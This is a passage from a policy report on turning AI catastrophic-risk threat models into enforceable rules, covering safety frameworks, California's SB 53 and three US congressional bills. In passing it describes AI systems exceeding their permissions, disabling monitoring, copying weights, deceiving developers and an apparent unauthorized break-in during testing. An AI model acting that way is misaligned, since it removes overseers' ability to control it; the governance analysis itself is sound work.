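The option is useful in all five futures, but CFG's aim is to strengthen Europe's strategic position, which is a different goal from reducing the risk of a catastrophe. In the Arms Race future, more capital for European AI developers might help Europe while adding another competitor to the race. Anyone who reuses this method for catastrophic risk should score each option by how much it changes the odds or the size of the harm.

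Several of the other options apply more directly to the running examples. AI-powered defenses for critical infrastructure would help in the misuse scenario. In the gradual scenario, CFG's proposal to make tax systems rely less on human labor would keep public services funded, but by Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning it could also make the state less dependent on its citizens.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) makes a more general case for measures like the infrastructure defenses. As more developers become able to build a dangerous model, restricting it gets harder, so society also has to reduce the harm that a given capability does once it has spread. The paper distinguishes between avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. In the misuse scenario, criminal penalties might deter some attackers, faster software repairs would defend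 the power grid, and spare transformers would shorten the blackout.

Emergency planning matters most when a danger develops too quickly for new laws. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes a strategy from the research organization RAND for the United States to spend money now to keep its options open. The strategy includes "break-glass" plans for crises, better information about where compute is, and technology to verify possible agreements. For the loss-of-control scenario, a break-glass plan could specify in advance which official may order a data center to disconnect and how its operator must respond. The plan would work only if staff noticed the problem while they could still shut the systems down.

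### The worst case

Broad measures may be too weak in the future that matters most. A spare transformer is useful after almost any blackout, but it does nothing against an AI system that has permanently escaped human control. CFG also deliberately favors robust, politically workable options over options that suit only one future, so it would probably leave out a measure that helps only in a takeoff, even if nothing else would work in that scenario.

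To illustrate the tradeoff with invented figures, suppose an ordinary future involves one unit of harm and the worst future involves 100. A broad measure prevents 30 percent of the harm in the ordinary future but only 2 percent in the worst one. A specialized measure prevents 20 percent of the harm in the worst future and none in the ordinary one.

| Measure | Harm prevented in an ordinary future | Harm prevented in the worst future |
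|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.3 units | 2 units |
| Specialized | 0 units | 20 units |

The broad measure prevents more harm on average if the worst future has a 1 percent chance, but the specialized measure prevents more if the chance is above about 1.6 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor favor broad measures because nobody can estimate such chances well. But choosing only broad measures still means judging that the worst future is unlikely or that nothing affordable would help.

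A government can avoid part of this choice by funding broad measures that a specialized measure would need later. Verification technology is a good candidate. CFG wants Europe to provide it as a neutral broker, and Plan A can't work without it. Even a government that doubts China will ever sign a deal has reason to pay for the research, because without it the government would have no way to check compliance if China did sign.

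## Writing a control point into a rule

Governments can fund research without telling anyone else what to do, but most measures against a catastrophe require a company or person to act differently. A control point shows where a change would help. To make that change happen, an official needs a rule detailed enough to enforce.

### Six parts of a usable rule

An actor, a legal power and a trigger are enough to recognize a policy lever, but an enforceable rule needs more detail because a company's lawyers will look for whatever the drafter left open. A usable rule states who must comply, what triggers the duty, what action is required, what evidence shows compliance, what happens if the rule is broken, and when it takes effect.

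Many recommendations contain only one or two of these parts. In a September letter to the Senate's leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote that "Auditing of AI models must be both mandatory and conducted independently." They also wanted more examination of models before companies deploy them internally or externally. Congressional staff could turn these requests into a bill, but no agency could enforce them as written. The table fills in the missing parts for the loss-of-control scenario, at the step where the company hands its research to AI systems. The rule and its numbers are invented.

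| Part | In the letter | In an enforceable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Duty-holder | AI companies | Any company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI research, including its affiliates |
| Trigger | Before deployment | Before AI systems may start training runs without an employee's approval |
| Required action | An independent audit | An auditor picked by the Commerce Department tries to make the systems exceed their permissions; the company fixes what the auditor finds |
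| Evidence | None | A log of who or what started each training run, and the auditor's report |
| Consequence | None | An order to withdraw the permission, plus a daily fine |
| Start date | None | Logs 90 days after enactment, audits after 180 days |

The trigger was the hardest part to write. "Before deployment" works for a public launch, which has a date, but internal use often begins with one engineer trying a new model. Somebody has to change a setting to give an AI system permission to start training runs, so the company and the auditor can agree on when that happened. The company could still evade the rule by having an employee approve 500 runs a day, which leaves less than a minute for each. A second trigger, such as AI systems proposing more than half of the company's training runs, would catch this.

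The rule also has to specify the required action, since "audit" could mean reading the company's own paperwork. Here the auditor tests whether the systems can start an unapproved run, disable the monitoring software or copy the model's weights. Passing shows only that these barriers held during the test, not that the systems have safe goals. The log also needs to be checked, because a company could leave runs out of it. An inspector can compare the compute in the log with the total that the company's data centers used.

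The size of the fine also matters. For a company that spends $10 billion a year on research, a single fine of $1 million equals less than an hour of spending. A fine of $1 million a day adds up to $365 million a year, or 3.65 percent of the research budget. A company might accept even that to lead a race, so the order to withdraw the permission probably matters more than the fine.

### If-then commitments

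Frontier developers started writing triggers for themselves in 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed with similar documents, now usually called safety frameworks. Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment, described their common form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain dangerous capability (the capability threshold), then certain safeguards must be in place, and the company delays development or deployment until they are.

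A rule that takes effect only when AI reaches a specified capability avoids much of the dispute over risk estimates. Someone who thinks AI is 30 years away from being able to help a novice build a biological weapon can accept a safeguard that applies only once it can, because the safeguard imposes almost no burden until then. People who disagree about the risk still have to agree on how to test for the capability and what counts as an adequate safeguard.

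*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the if-then form in risk management terms. A *key risk indicator* is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A *key control indicator* measures how well a safeguard works. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator has to reach a threshold of its own. A company should also state its *risk tolerance*, the most risk it will accept, and use a risk model to show that the two thresholds keep the remaining risk below that level.

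An invented calculation for the misuse scenario shows how these parts fit together. Suppose a company tolerates a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that its model causes a regional blackout. Its risk model puts the chance at 1 in 100 if the model can find flaws in power grid software and has no safeguards. Safeguards that stop a share *s* of attackers leave a risk of

0.01 × (1 − s),

which is within the tolerance only if *s* is at least 0.9. The commitment would therefore be that if the model finds such flaws in tests, the safeguards must stop at least 90 percent of attackers. With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, they would have to stop 99 percent.

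Stopping 90 percent of *attempts* is a much weaker standard, because an attacker who can make ten independent attempts would have about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting through at least once. If a company publishes the 90 percent figure without its tolerance or its risk model, outsiders can't tell whether 90 percent is enough.

### From company policies to statutes

Safety frameworks offer the clearest route so far from a threat model to a law. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks, to define thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. No regulator could enforce these promises, but legislators soon had published policies to build on.

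| Text | What it took from the frameworks | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Thresholds, planned safeguards and the promise to stop | A regulator, penalties and a common threshold |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | A framework with levels of risk, safeguards and a decision on whether to proceed | Fixed capability thresholds that apply to every company |
| California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) | A public framework with thresholds and safeguards, which the company must follow | Official safety standards, compulsory outside audits and a power to block models |
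| New York's RAISE Act (signed 2025, amended 2026) | Largely the same as California | Largely the same as California |

The European Code makes the most use of threat models. It lists four risks that every signatory has to consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offense and harmful manipulation. Signatories must write scenarios for the serious risks they identify and model how the harm could happen. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act duties behind the Code are binding, and a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with them.

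California requires large frontier developers to explain in their frameworks how they set thresholds, choose safeguards and manage the risks of internal use. It usually gives them 15 days to report a safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will give developers 72 hours, and the state is setting up an office to oversee them. An earlier version of the act banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law dropped the ban.

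California had rejected a similar ban in Senate Bill 1047, which would have prohibited the release of models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state Board of Frontier Models (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Governor Newsom agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe and that companies should adopt safety protocols, but he vetoed the bill because he thought it lacked an empirical basis. The duties that remained in both states are mostly ones that leading companies had already accepted. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on publishing and implementing frameworks, and LawAI found similar duties in a federal draft from June 2026.

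The "then" half of the commitment became weaker when it was written into law. In Karnofsky's version, a company without adequate safeguards has to wait. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but the developer decides what the framework promises. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep it vague, because a statement that the company "may consider" pausing is much harder to violate than a promise to pause when a model reaches a certain test score. According to Stelling and colleagues, it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

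### How thin the frameworks can be

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the strictness of the criteria doesn't fully explain the low scores.

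Several of the weakest areas concern threat modeling. The median score for risk identification, which includes working out how a danger would lead to harm, was 16 percent. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks, because they mainly work from fixed categories such as biological weapons and hacking. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance. They often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, which makes a calculation like the one for the blackout impossible.

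For loss of control, companies typically described open research questions instead of safeguards. The evaluation also found that some companies judge their risk relative to their competitors'. If one company lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs without breaking any commitment. Most frameworks don't make clear who makes the final decision about a pause.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it promised. Scoring also involved judgment. The criteria come from an earlier paper by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos also co-wrote the evaluation, so the scores partly measure how closely companies follow an approach Campos helped develop. The examples of vague wording are stronger evidence than the exact percentages, because anyone can check them against the frameworks.

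A legislature that requires companies to publish a framework may therefore get one with no usable trigger. The legislature can respond by specifying the minimum a framework must contain, as the European Code does, or by setting the safety standards itself.

### Three bills in Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. Targeted News Service carried the announcements of two of them, the SAFE AI Act's draft text on December 2 and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act a day later. The third is a revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which dates from July. Hashim and colleagues compare the three and consider SAFE the strongest. All three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department oversee the testing of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

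| | SAFE | MONITOR | FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Internal or external deployment | Release | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model, in the July version |
| Tester | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
| Power to block | The commerce secretary can block a release | No release without approval | Yes, but no binding federal safety standards |
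| State law | Stronger state laws remain | Stronger state laws remain | Stronger state laws remain |
| Start date | Emergency powers almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | Not reported | Not reported |

**Trigger.** A test before release would help in the misuse scenario but not in the loss-of-control scenario, which begins inside the company. SAFE covers both by requiring tests before internal deployment as well. The July version of FRONTIER did less. It would have required large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use, and all frontier developers to publish a report when they deployed a new or substantially modified model, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

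In that version, who had duties also depended on the developer's size. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) started from a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes three tiers of developers based on compute, revenue and spending. Tiers let Congress reserve the costliest duties for a few companies without exempting everyone else.

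**Tester.** Independent verification organizations (IVOs) are private auditors that the government would license. The Foundation for American Innovation expects competition to improve them, since no developer wants a slow or incompetent auditor, and the Commerce Department could revoke the license of any that does shoddy work. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* adds that many of the necessary tests don't exist yet, which is a reason to let several organizations try to develop them.

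But a developer that chooses its own auditor may prefer a lenient one. The threat to withdraw a license works only if officials can recognize a bad audit, which requires testing experts of their own. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* presents the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already evaluates models, as an obvious alternative. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry built from scratch. For so few companies, government testing seems the better choice if Congress pays for enough staff. If it doesn't, assigning private auditors at random would at least stop developers from choosing a lenient one.

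**Power to block.** The bills differ in what happens when officials do nothing. Under MONITOR's licensing system, a model cannot be released until somebody approves it, so an understaffed agency would hold up harmless models and face pressure to approve them without proper review. If models can instead be released unless officials block them, an understaffed agency may miss a dangerous one. Under an earlier draft of FRONTIER, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a model after a verifier found it too dangerous.

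MONITOR would largely put current practice into law. The Center for American Progress recounts that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 widely only after officials agreed. Because the government already has informal influence, a weak statute could leave it with less power than it has now. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, makes this criticism of a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. He thinks the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

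The proposals' treatment of state law changed within six months. The June draft that preceded FRONTIER would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor, was still praising uniform standards over a "fifty-state patchwork" in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. By December, none of the three bills would have overridden stronger state laws. Representative Sara Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's announcement.

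Separate Senate talks had taken the opposite approach. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes plans to let the federal government block models, subject to appeal in court, and to override state laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the senators disagreed about who should run the tests and that the talks had stalled by late September.

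Overriding state law is especially risky when the federal requirements take effect later. If Congress canceled California's reporting duties at once but delayed the federal ones by 18 months, developers would have no reporting duties to either government during that time. SAFE avoids this gap by leaving state laws in place.

**Start date.** During SAFE's 18-month delay, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a dangerous model but would lack most of the bill's ways to detect the danger. An agency needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, but at Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations when the bill passed would take roughly 3 × 10²⁴ when its standards took effect.

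Congress could shorten the most dangerous part of the delay by starting some duties earlier than others. Companies can report incidents and keep logs long before an agency finishes its standards. The White House evidently thinks some duties can start within weeks, since it gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

### SAFE's power over the pace of development

SAFE is the first of these bills to address the speed of AI development directly. It would let CAISI require a company to set and follow limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on the inputs to their development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. In the loss-of-control scenario, this power applies to the step where the company hands its research to AI systems.

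CAISI could use it to impose the cap on research compute that Kokotajlo proposed to the Senate. Limits on inputs like compute would probably be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, because inspectors can count chip-hours, while a limit on capability growth needs a scale everyone agrees on. Companies also can't always predict how capable their next model will be.

The clause gives CAISI a power but doesn't require the agency to use it. CAISI could leave it unused under pressure from companies, or from a president who wanted American AI to develop as fast as possible. Congress could add an automatic trigger. For example, CAISI might have to set a limit within 30 days of learning that AI systems had started more than half of a company's training runs, unless it publicly explained why no limit was necessary.

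Even a bill with all six parts can fail if nobody builds the office to enforce it. The forum post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the July bill established the responsible under secretary of commerce in a single line among its definitions. That official would have had to write the minimum requirements for frameworks, license the auditors, prevent conflicts of interest and define a "substantial modification." That definition alone would have determined how often the duty to publish a report applied. The June draft had at least authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, according to LawAI.

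### Does the rule still reach the dangerous step?

A control point can get lost while lawmakers negotiate a bill, or later as technology changes. California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026, long enough to compare it with the three running examples.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk may not cover the misuse scenario. It covers the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of several listed things, including a cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision." In the misuse scenario, five people choose the target and direct the model. A developer could argue that the definition excludes such an attack and that the law therefore doesn't require its framework to address the danger. The definition would cover the attack if the five people gave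 the model a general order and let it do the rest.

In the loss-of-control scenario, the law does apply to AI use inside the company. Large developers have to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They also send summaries of their assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. But the law doesn't require them to disclose how much of their research is done by AI systems, or limit that share. The law doesn't cover the gradual scenario at all, because no single incident causes the harm.

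Singer, Bateman and colleagues would probably not count all of this as failure. *Trust but Verify*, their November report for the Carnegie Endowment on carrying out the law, describes the law's main purpose as producing evidence for later policy. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check the disclosures. How well this works depends on decisions California still has to make, such as how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials should sort through incident reports. The report also calls for the state to strengthen outside evaluation and to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research, which would begin to address the gap in the loss-of-control scenario.

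They want the state to receive enough information about serious incidents, and the break-in at Hugging Face shows why this is a concern. Under Senate Bill 53, a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around the developer's controls counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Because the break-in happened during a test and hurt nobody, OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report it to California, but a law meant to gather evidence should capture such an early warning. The legislature could fix this by adding a model's unauthorized access to another organization's systems to the list of critical safety incidents, whether or not anyone is injured.

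## Choosing a form of analysis: what was acted on since 2022

Even a well-drafted rule needs support from officials. Writers on AI risk have tried to persuade them with open letters and statements, policy briefs, narrative scenarios, probability estimates, studies of supply chains, and capability thresholds with tests. Since 2022, the US government has restricted chip exports and three states have passed laws on frontier models, so we can compare what followed each form of analysis.

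Showing that an analysis caused a measure is much harder. The analysis probably mattered little if officials had planned the measure before the analysis appeared, and probably mattered more if the measure contains an unusual detail from it, such as a new kind of document that companies must publish. A known route from the analysis to the measure is also evidence of influence, for example when an author takes a job at the agency that later writes the rule. Even then, nobody can observe what the officials would have done without the analysis.

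### The pause letter

In an open letter published on March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter specified an actor, an action and a trigger, but no legal power that a government could use. More than 30,000 people signed it.

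No major laboratory paused. By September, Meta had released Llama 2 and Anthropic Claude 2 (Euronews, 2023). The letter was cited at a US Senate hearing, and the European Parliament sent a formal reply. Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, said his team hadn't expected such a response. But in the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained of "a lot of talk" and no new laws.

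After a year, *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) reported more action, listing President Biden's executive order on AI, the Bletchley Declaration and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. Aguirre, the institute's executive director, still considered the most powerful systems largely ungoverned.

These measures came after the letter, but that is weak evidence that the letter caused them. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. EU negotiators strengthened its rules for general-purpose models during 2023, but national governments had already added such models to their version of the text in December 2022. ChatGPT, released on November 30, 2022, gave politicians a reason to worry about AI that didn't depend on the letter.

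The Statement on AI Risk raises the same problem. It may have made the Bletchley summit easier to justify, but it probably didn't start the planning. The British government announced the summit eight days after the statement came out on May 30, 2023, and governments rarely plan a summit that quickly. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had also met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic the week before the statement.

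### The seven recommendations of 2023

Three weeks after the letter, the Future of Life Institute published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief for governments. Its seven recommendations come much closer to policy levers than the letter does. Their status as of December 2026 varies widely.

1. Outside audits and certification are partly in law. The institute wanted accredited auditors to certify powerful models before anyone could deploy them. Illinois now requires yearly independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, as Edinger (2026), in *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, explains. The governor signed the law on July 6, 2026, 39 months after the brief. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two new California laws. One creates a registry and bars unregistered auditors from working,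 and the other has a state agency convene groups to write auditing standards. Virginia has only ordered a study of licensing. None of these laws requires a certificate before deployment, so a developer in Illinois could use a model for months before the next audit.

2. Limits on access to compute are mostly missing. The institute wanted developers to complete a risk assessment before they could use large amounts of compute. Chip sellers and cloud providers would check their customers' identities, and the chips' built-in software would alert regulators to unauthorized training runs. Compute thresholds now trigger reporting duties, but they don't restrict access. The Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers in January 2024 and had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

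3. National AI agencies exist, but not all of them can enforce anything. The institute adopted a 2021 design by the economist Anton Korinek, in which an agency decides which systems to oversee, orders impact assessments and acts on the risks they reveal. The European Commission's AI Office comes fairly close, because the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models. CAISI, its US counterpart, has no comparable power.

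4. Strict liability for developers of general-purpose AI is not in US law. The European Union's updated Product Liability Directive comes closer, because from December 9, 2026, victims of defective software won't have to prove negligence.

5. Compulsory watermarks in model weights are not in US or EU law. The institute proposed them after someone leaked Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023, because a hidden mark could help trace the leaker. California instead requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, and the EU requires adequate security for the most capable models. These duties are probably more useful, since a watermark can't call back copies that are already online.

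6. Public funding for safety research has grown, but mostly through budget decisions. The institute contrasted nearly $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2022 with an estimated 100 full-time safety researchers, and wanted any new national AI laboratory to spend at least 25 percent of its resources on safety. Britain announced £100 million in April 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. No US or EU law seems to reserve a fixed share for safety.

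7. Labels for AI-generated content are largely in law. The EU AI Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines and developers to mark synthetic media, and California has similar laws. The institute also wanted AI systems to put their users' interests first, for example when recommending a flight or a medicine. That broader duty is still missing.

Labeling is the recommendation closest to full adoption, but it helps the least in the three running examples. A label on a video wouldn't stop any of the attackers in the misuse scenario, and the automated researchers in the loss-of-control scenario don't pretend to be human.

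The laws that match the brief are also hard to attribute to it, because lawmakers could have found most of its ideas elsewhere. The institute wrote that its list largely reflected a consensus among experts, and the brief drew on the draft AI Act, Korinek's design and a 2019 California law that already required some bots to identify themselves.

### *AI 2027* and the vice president

*AI 2027* reached Vice President JD Vance, a more powerful reader than most policy papers get. In May 2025, a few weeks after its release, he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

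One can read this answer as a failure of the scenario, since a race with a Chinese company drives much of the plot and Vance came away worried that a pause would let China win. But many politicians at the time would have dismissed the idea of a pause, and it was also unusual for such a senior official to treat it as an open question.

No adopted measure seems to have resulted from Vance's reading. For the next year, the Trump administration mostly promoted AI development and opposed state regulation. The first clear change came 14 months after the scenario's release. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of advanced models, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). A national security memorandum followed three days later. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI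 Governance* (Klare, 2026) interprets both as signs of a more cautious approach.

The content of the two directives doesn't fit *AI 2027* well. The scenario's main danger is automated AI research that produces systems with hidden goals, whereas the order is about hacking. The memorandum also directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. A more likely cause is Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills that Anthropic had announced two months before the order.

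Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reports that Vance has since expressed another worry, about treating AI systems as people, and contrasts it with the administration's support for deregulation. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear how his views might become policy on AI and jobs. As vice president, he can't issue executive orders himself, though he can persuade the president to do so.

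Millions of people read the scenario, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) introduction to a July interview with Daniel Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours podcast. By then, his team had published *AI 2040* and could offer officials an international deal as well as smaller measures, such as tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, building expertise in government and requiring companies to use at least 80 percent of their compute to serve customers. The team gave its full plan, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. In Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo defended recommending "what would actually be good" to an audience that probably won't listen.

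Eighteen months after *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo presented two such measures to the Senate subcommittee. The scenario probably helped him get invited, but a senator who had read only *AI 2027* would not have known what to vote for.

### The October 2022 chip controls

The most consequential measure in this comparison followed an analysis of the chip supply chain. In April 2020, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn published *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. Khan worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Khan and Flynn traced who makes the machines that chip factories need and found that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands dominated production of the most advanced ones. By restricting sales of these machines, the three countries could keep China from making its own advanced chips.

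This analysis supplied almost everything a drafter needs by identifying a step that China couldn't easily avoid, the few companies that controlled it, and the governments with legal power over those companies. In March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, also recommended that the three countries coordinate controls on chipmaking machines.

On October 7, 2022, 30 months after Khan and Flynn's paper, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security imposed export controls on China. The controls covered chipmaking equipment, as Khan and Flynn had proposed, and went further by restricting the most advanced AI chips. Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own rules on equipment in 2023.

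Several people had meanwhile moved from CSET into government. Jason Matheny, its founding director and a member of the national commission, took a senior technology post in the White House in 2021 and left a few months before the rule came out. Tarun Chhabra, a CSET senior fellow, became senior director for technology at the National Security Council. Khan later worked at the council and the Commerce Department. The rule therefore passes two of the three checks, because it closely matches the analysis and the analysis had a known route into government.

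It does worse on the remaining check, because officials had begun restricting China's access to chip technology before CSET's staff joined the White House. The first Trump administration had pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China, and in 2020 it cut off the Chinese company Huawei from chips made with American technology. The research probably had more influence on which items the government restricted than on the decision to restrict China.

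The Commerce Department justified the controls by citing China's military modernization, weapons programs and surveillance, and didn't mention AI systems escaping human control. The analysis succeeded because it served a goal both parties in Washington already shared.

The government's treatment of the domestic version of the idea supports this reading. The same concentrated supply chain would let the US government supervise large training runs by American companies, as the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. The government used the analysis to restrain a rival but not its own companies. Even the export rules let Chinese developers rent chips from cloud providers, a gap the institute had pointed out. Senator Tim Scott was still raising this problem at the Nvidia hearing in December 2026.

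### Surveys and forecasting tournaments

Arguments for regulation have often cited probability estimates, but apparently no rule has been based on them. The institute's brief cites a 2022 survey of more than 700 AI experts, nearly half of whom gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Estimates from the forecasting tournament of the same year were much lower. Biden's executive order, the EU AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 cite neither the survey nor the tournament.

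This is unsurprising, because a survey doesn't give regulators a condition they can check to decide when a rule applies. An inspector can check whether a company used more than 10²⁶ operations, but not whether the risk of extinction has passed 10 percent. An agency that based a costly duty on such a figure would also have to explain in court why it chose one group's estimate over another's. This is a practical version of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection.

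Estimates may still influence how seriously officials take the subject. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a September survey of current and former government officials, nearly half of whom had served in the Defense Department. The result suggests that concern about losing control of AI has spread well beyond AI researchers, although people who worry about the subject may be more likely to answer. Knowing which measures these officials would support would be more useful to someone drafting a bill.

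### The forms compared

Capability thresholds had the most direct influence on the text of laws, since California began requiring safety frameworks only two years after Anthropic published the first one.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency of this kind is the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But leading companies had already accepted most of these duties, so this success doesn't show that thresholds can win support for stricter rules.

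| Form and example | Lever it named | What followed | Time | Evidence that it was a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter: the pause letter | A six-month pause, with no legal power specified | Hearings and a parliamentary reply, but no pause | Under six months | Strong for the attention, weak for later laws |
| Policy brief: the institute's seven recommendations | Audits, limits on compute, liability and others | Partial versions in state and EU law | 39 months until Illinois required audits | Weak, because most of the ideas were older |
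| Narrative scenario: *AI 2027* | None | Vance read it; two cautious directives in 2026 | Weeks; 14 months | Strong for the attention, very weak for the directives |
| Probability estimates: the 2022 survey and tournament | None | No rule that cites them | None | None |
| Supply-chain analysis: Khan and Flynn | Export controls on chipmaking machines | The October 2022 controls | 30 months | Fairly strong for the content, weaker for the decision to act |
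| Capability thresholds: company frameworks | Safeguards once a model passes a test | State laws and the EU Code of Practice | About two years until California's law | Strong for the form of the duty, weaker for its strictness |

An author can combine these forms. The institute used a letter to get attention and a brief to say what governments should do, and the AI Futures Project used a forecast and then a plan. Someone who already has access to an agency may need only a supply-chain analysis with a list of items to control.

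### How the comparison can mislead

The chip controls are famous because the government adopted them. Think tanks have published many other supply-chain studies that no official used, and few people remember those. Suppose analysts wrote 200 such studies and governments acted on four, while campaigners wrote ten open letters and governments acted on one. Counting only the successes would favor supply-chain studies by four to one, although a letter was five times as likely to succeed. A fair comparison would need a list of everything published in each form, which does not appear to exist.

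Analyses also start with very different political advantages, so the table can't separate the effect of their form from the effect of what they recommend. Khan and Flynn offered a way to hold back China when both parties wanted one, while the pause letter called on American companies to stop their most valuable work. If the two had swapped forms, with an open letter against chip exports and a careful supply-chain study in favor of a pause, the government might well have made the same choices.

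Sometimes the person matters more than the paper. Matheny and Chhabra could explain chip supply chains to colleagues who had never read a CSET report. The policy preference may also have come first, since an administration that already wants export controls will hire people who know how to design them. Access alone is not enough, however. Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, submitted a statement to the Senate's AI forums in 2023, but he was only advising the people who would decide, and Congress still hasn't passed the institute's main recommendations.

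Counting adopted measures also misses slow changes in what people are willing to discuss. In the institute's six-month review, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compared governments before the letter to someone who answers a warning about approaching aliens with an out-of-office reply. After the letter, he thought, they had at least read the warning. In September 2026, Kokotajlo told the Senate that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier." Anthropic announced its six-week delay three years and eight months after the letter.

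The letter may well have made such statements easier to make. But models also became far more capable during those years, and their developers had new evidence of danger. Anyone can credit an early warning with whatever happens later, and no outcome would prove them wrong. Interviews with the officials and executives who changed their minds would be better evidence of the letter's influence than the order of events.

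### Did industry opposition decide the outcome?

A more radical criticism is that the form of analysis hardly matters. On this view, experts have known the right levers for years, and governments haven't used them because AI companies and their investors opposed them.

The institute's brief is the best evidence that many levers were known early. Its first four recommendations, from April 2023, cover outside audits, compute, a regulator and liability, and Congress was still debating all of them in late 2026. A shortage of proposals can't explain the lack of progress, because members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In late September, *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only action Congress could plausibly take before the midterm elections was a weak measure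 on electricity costs.

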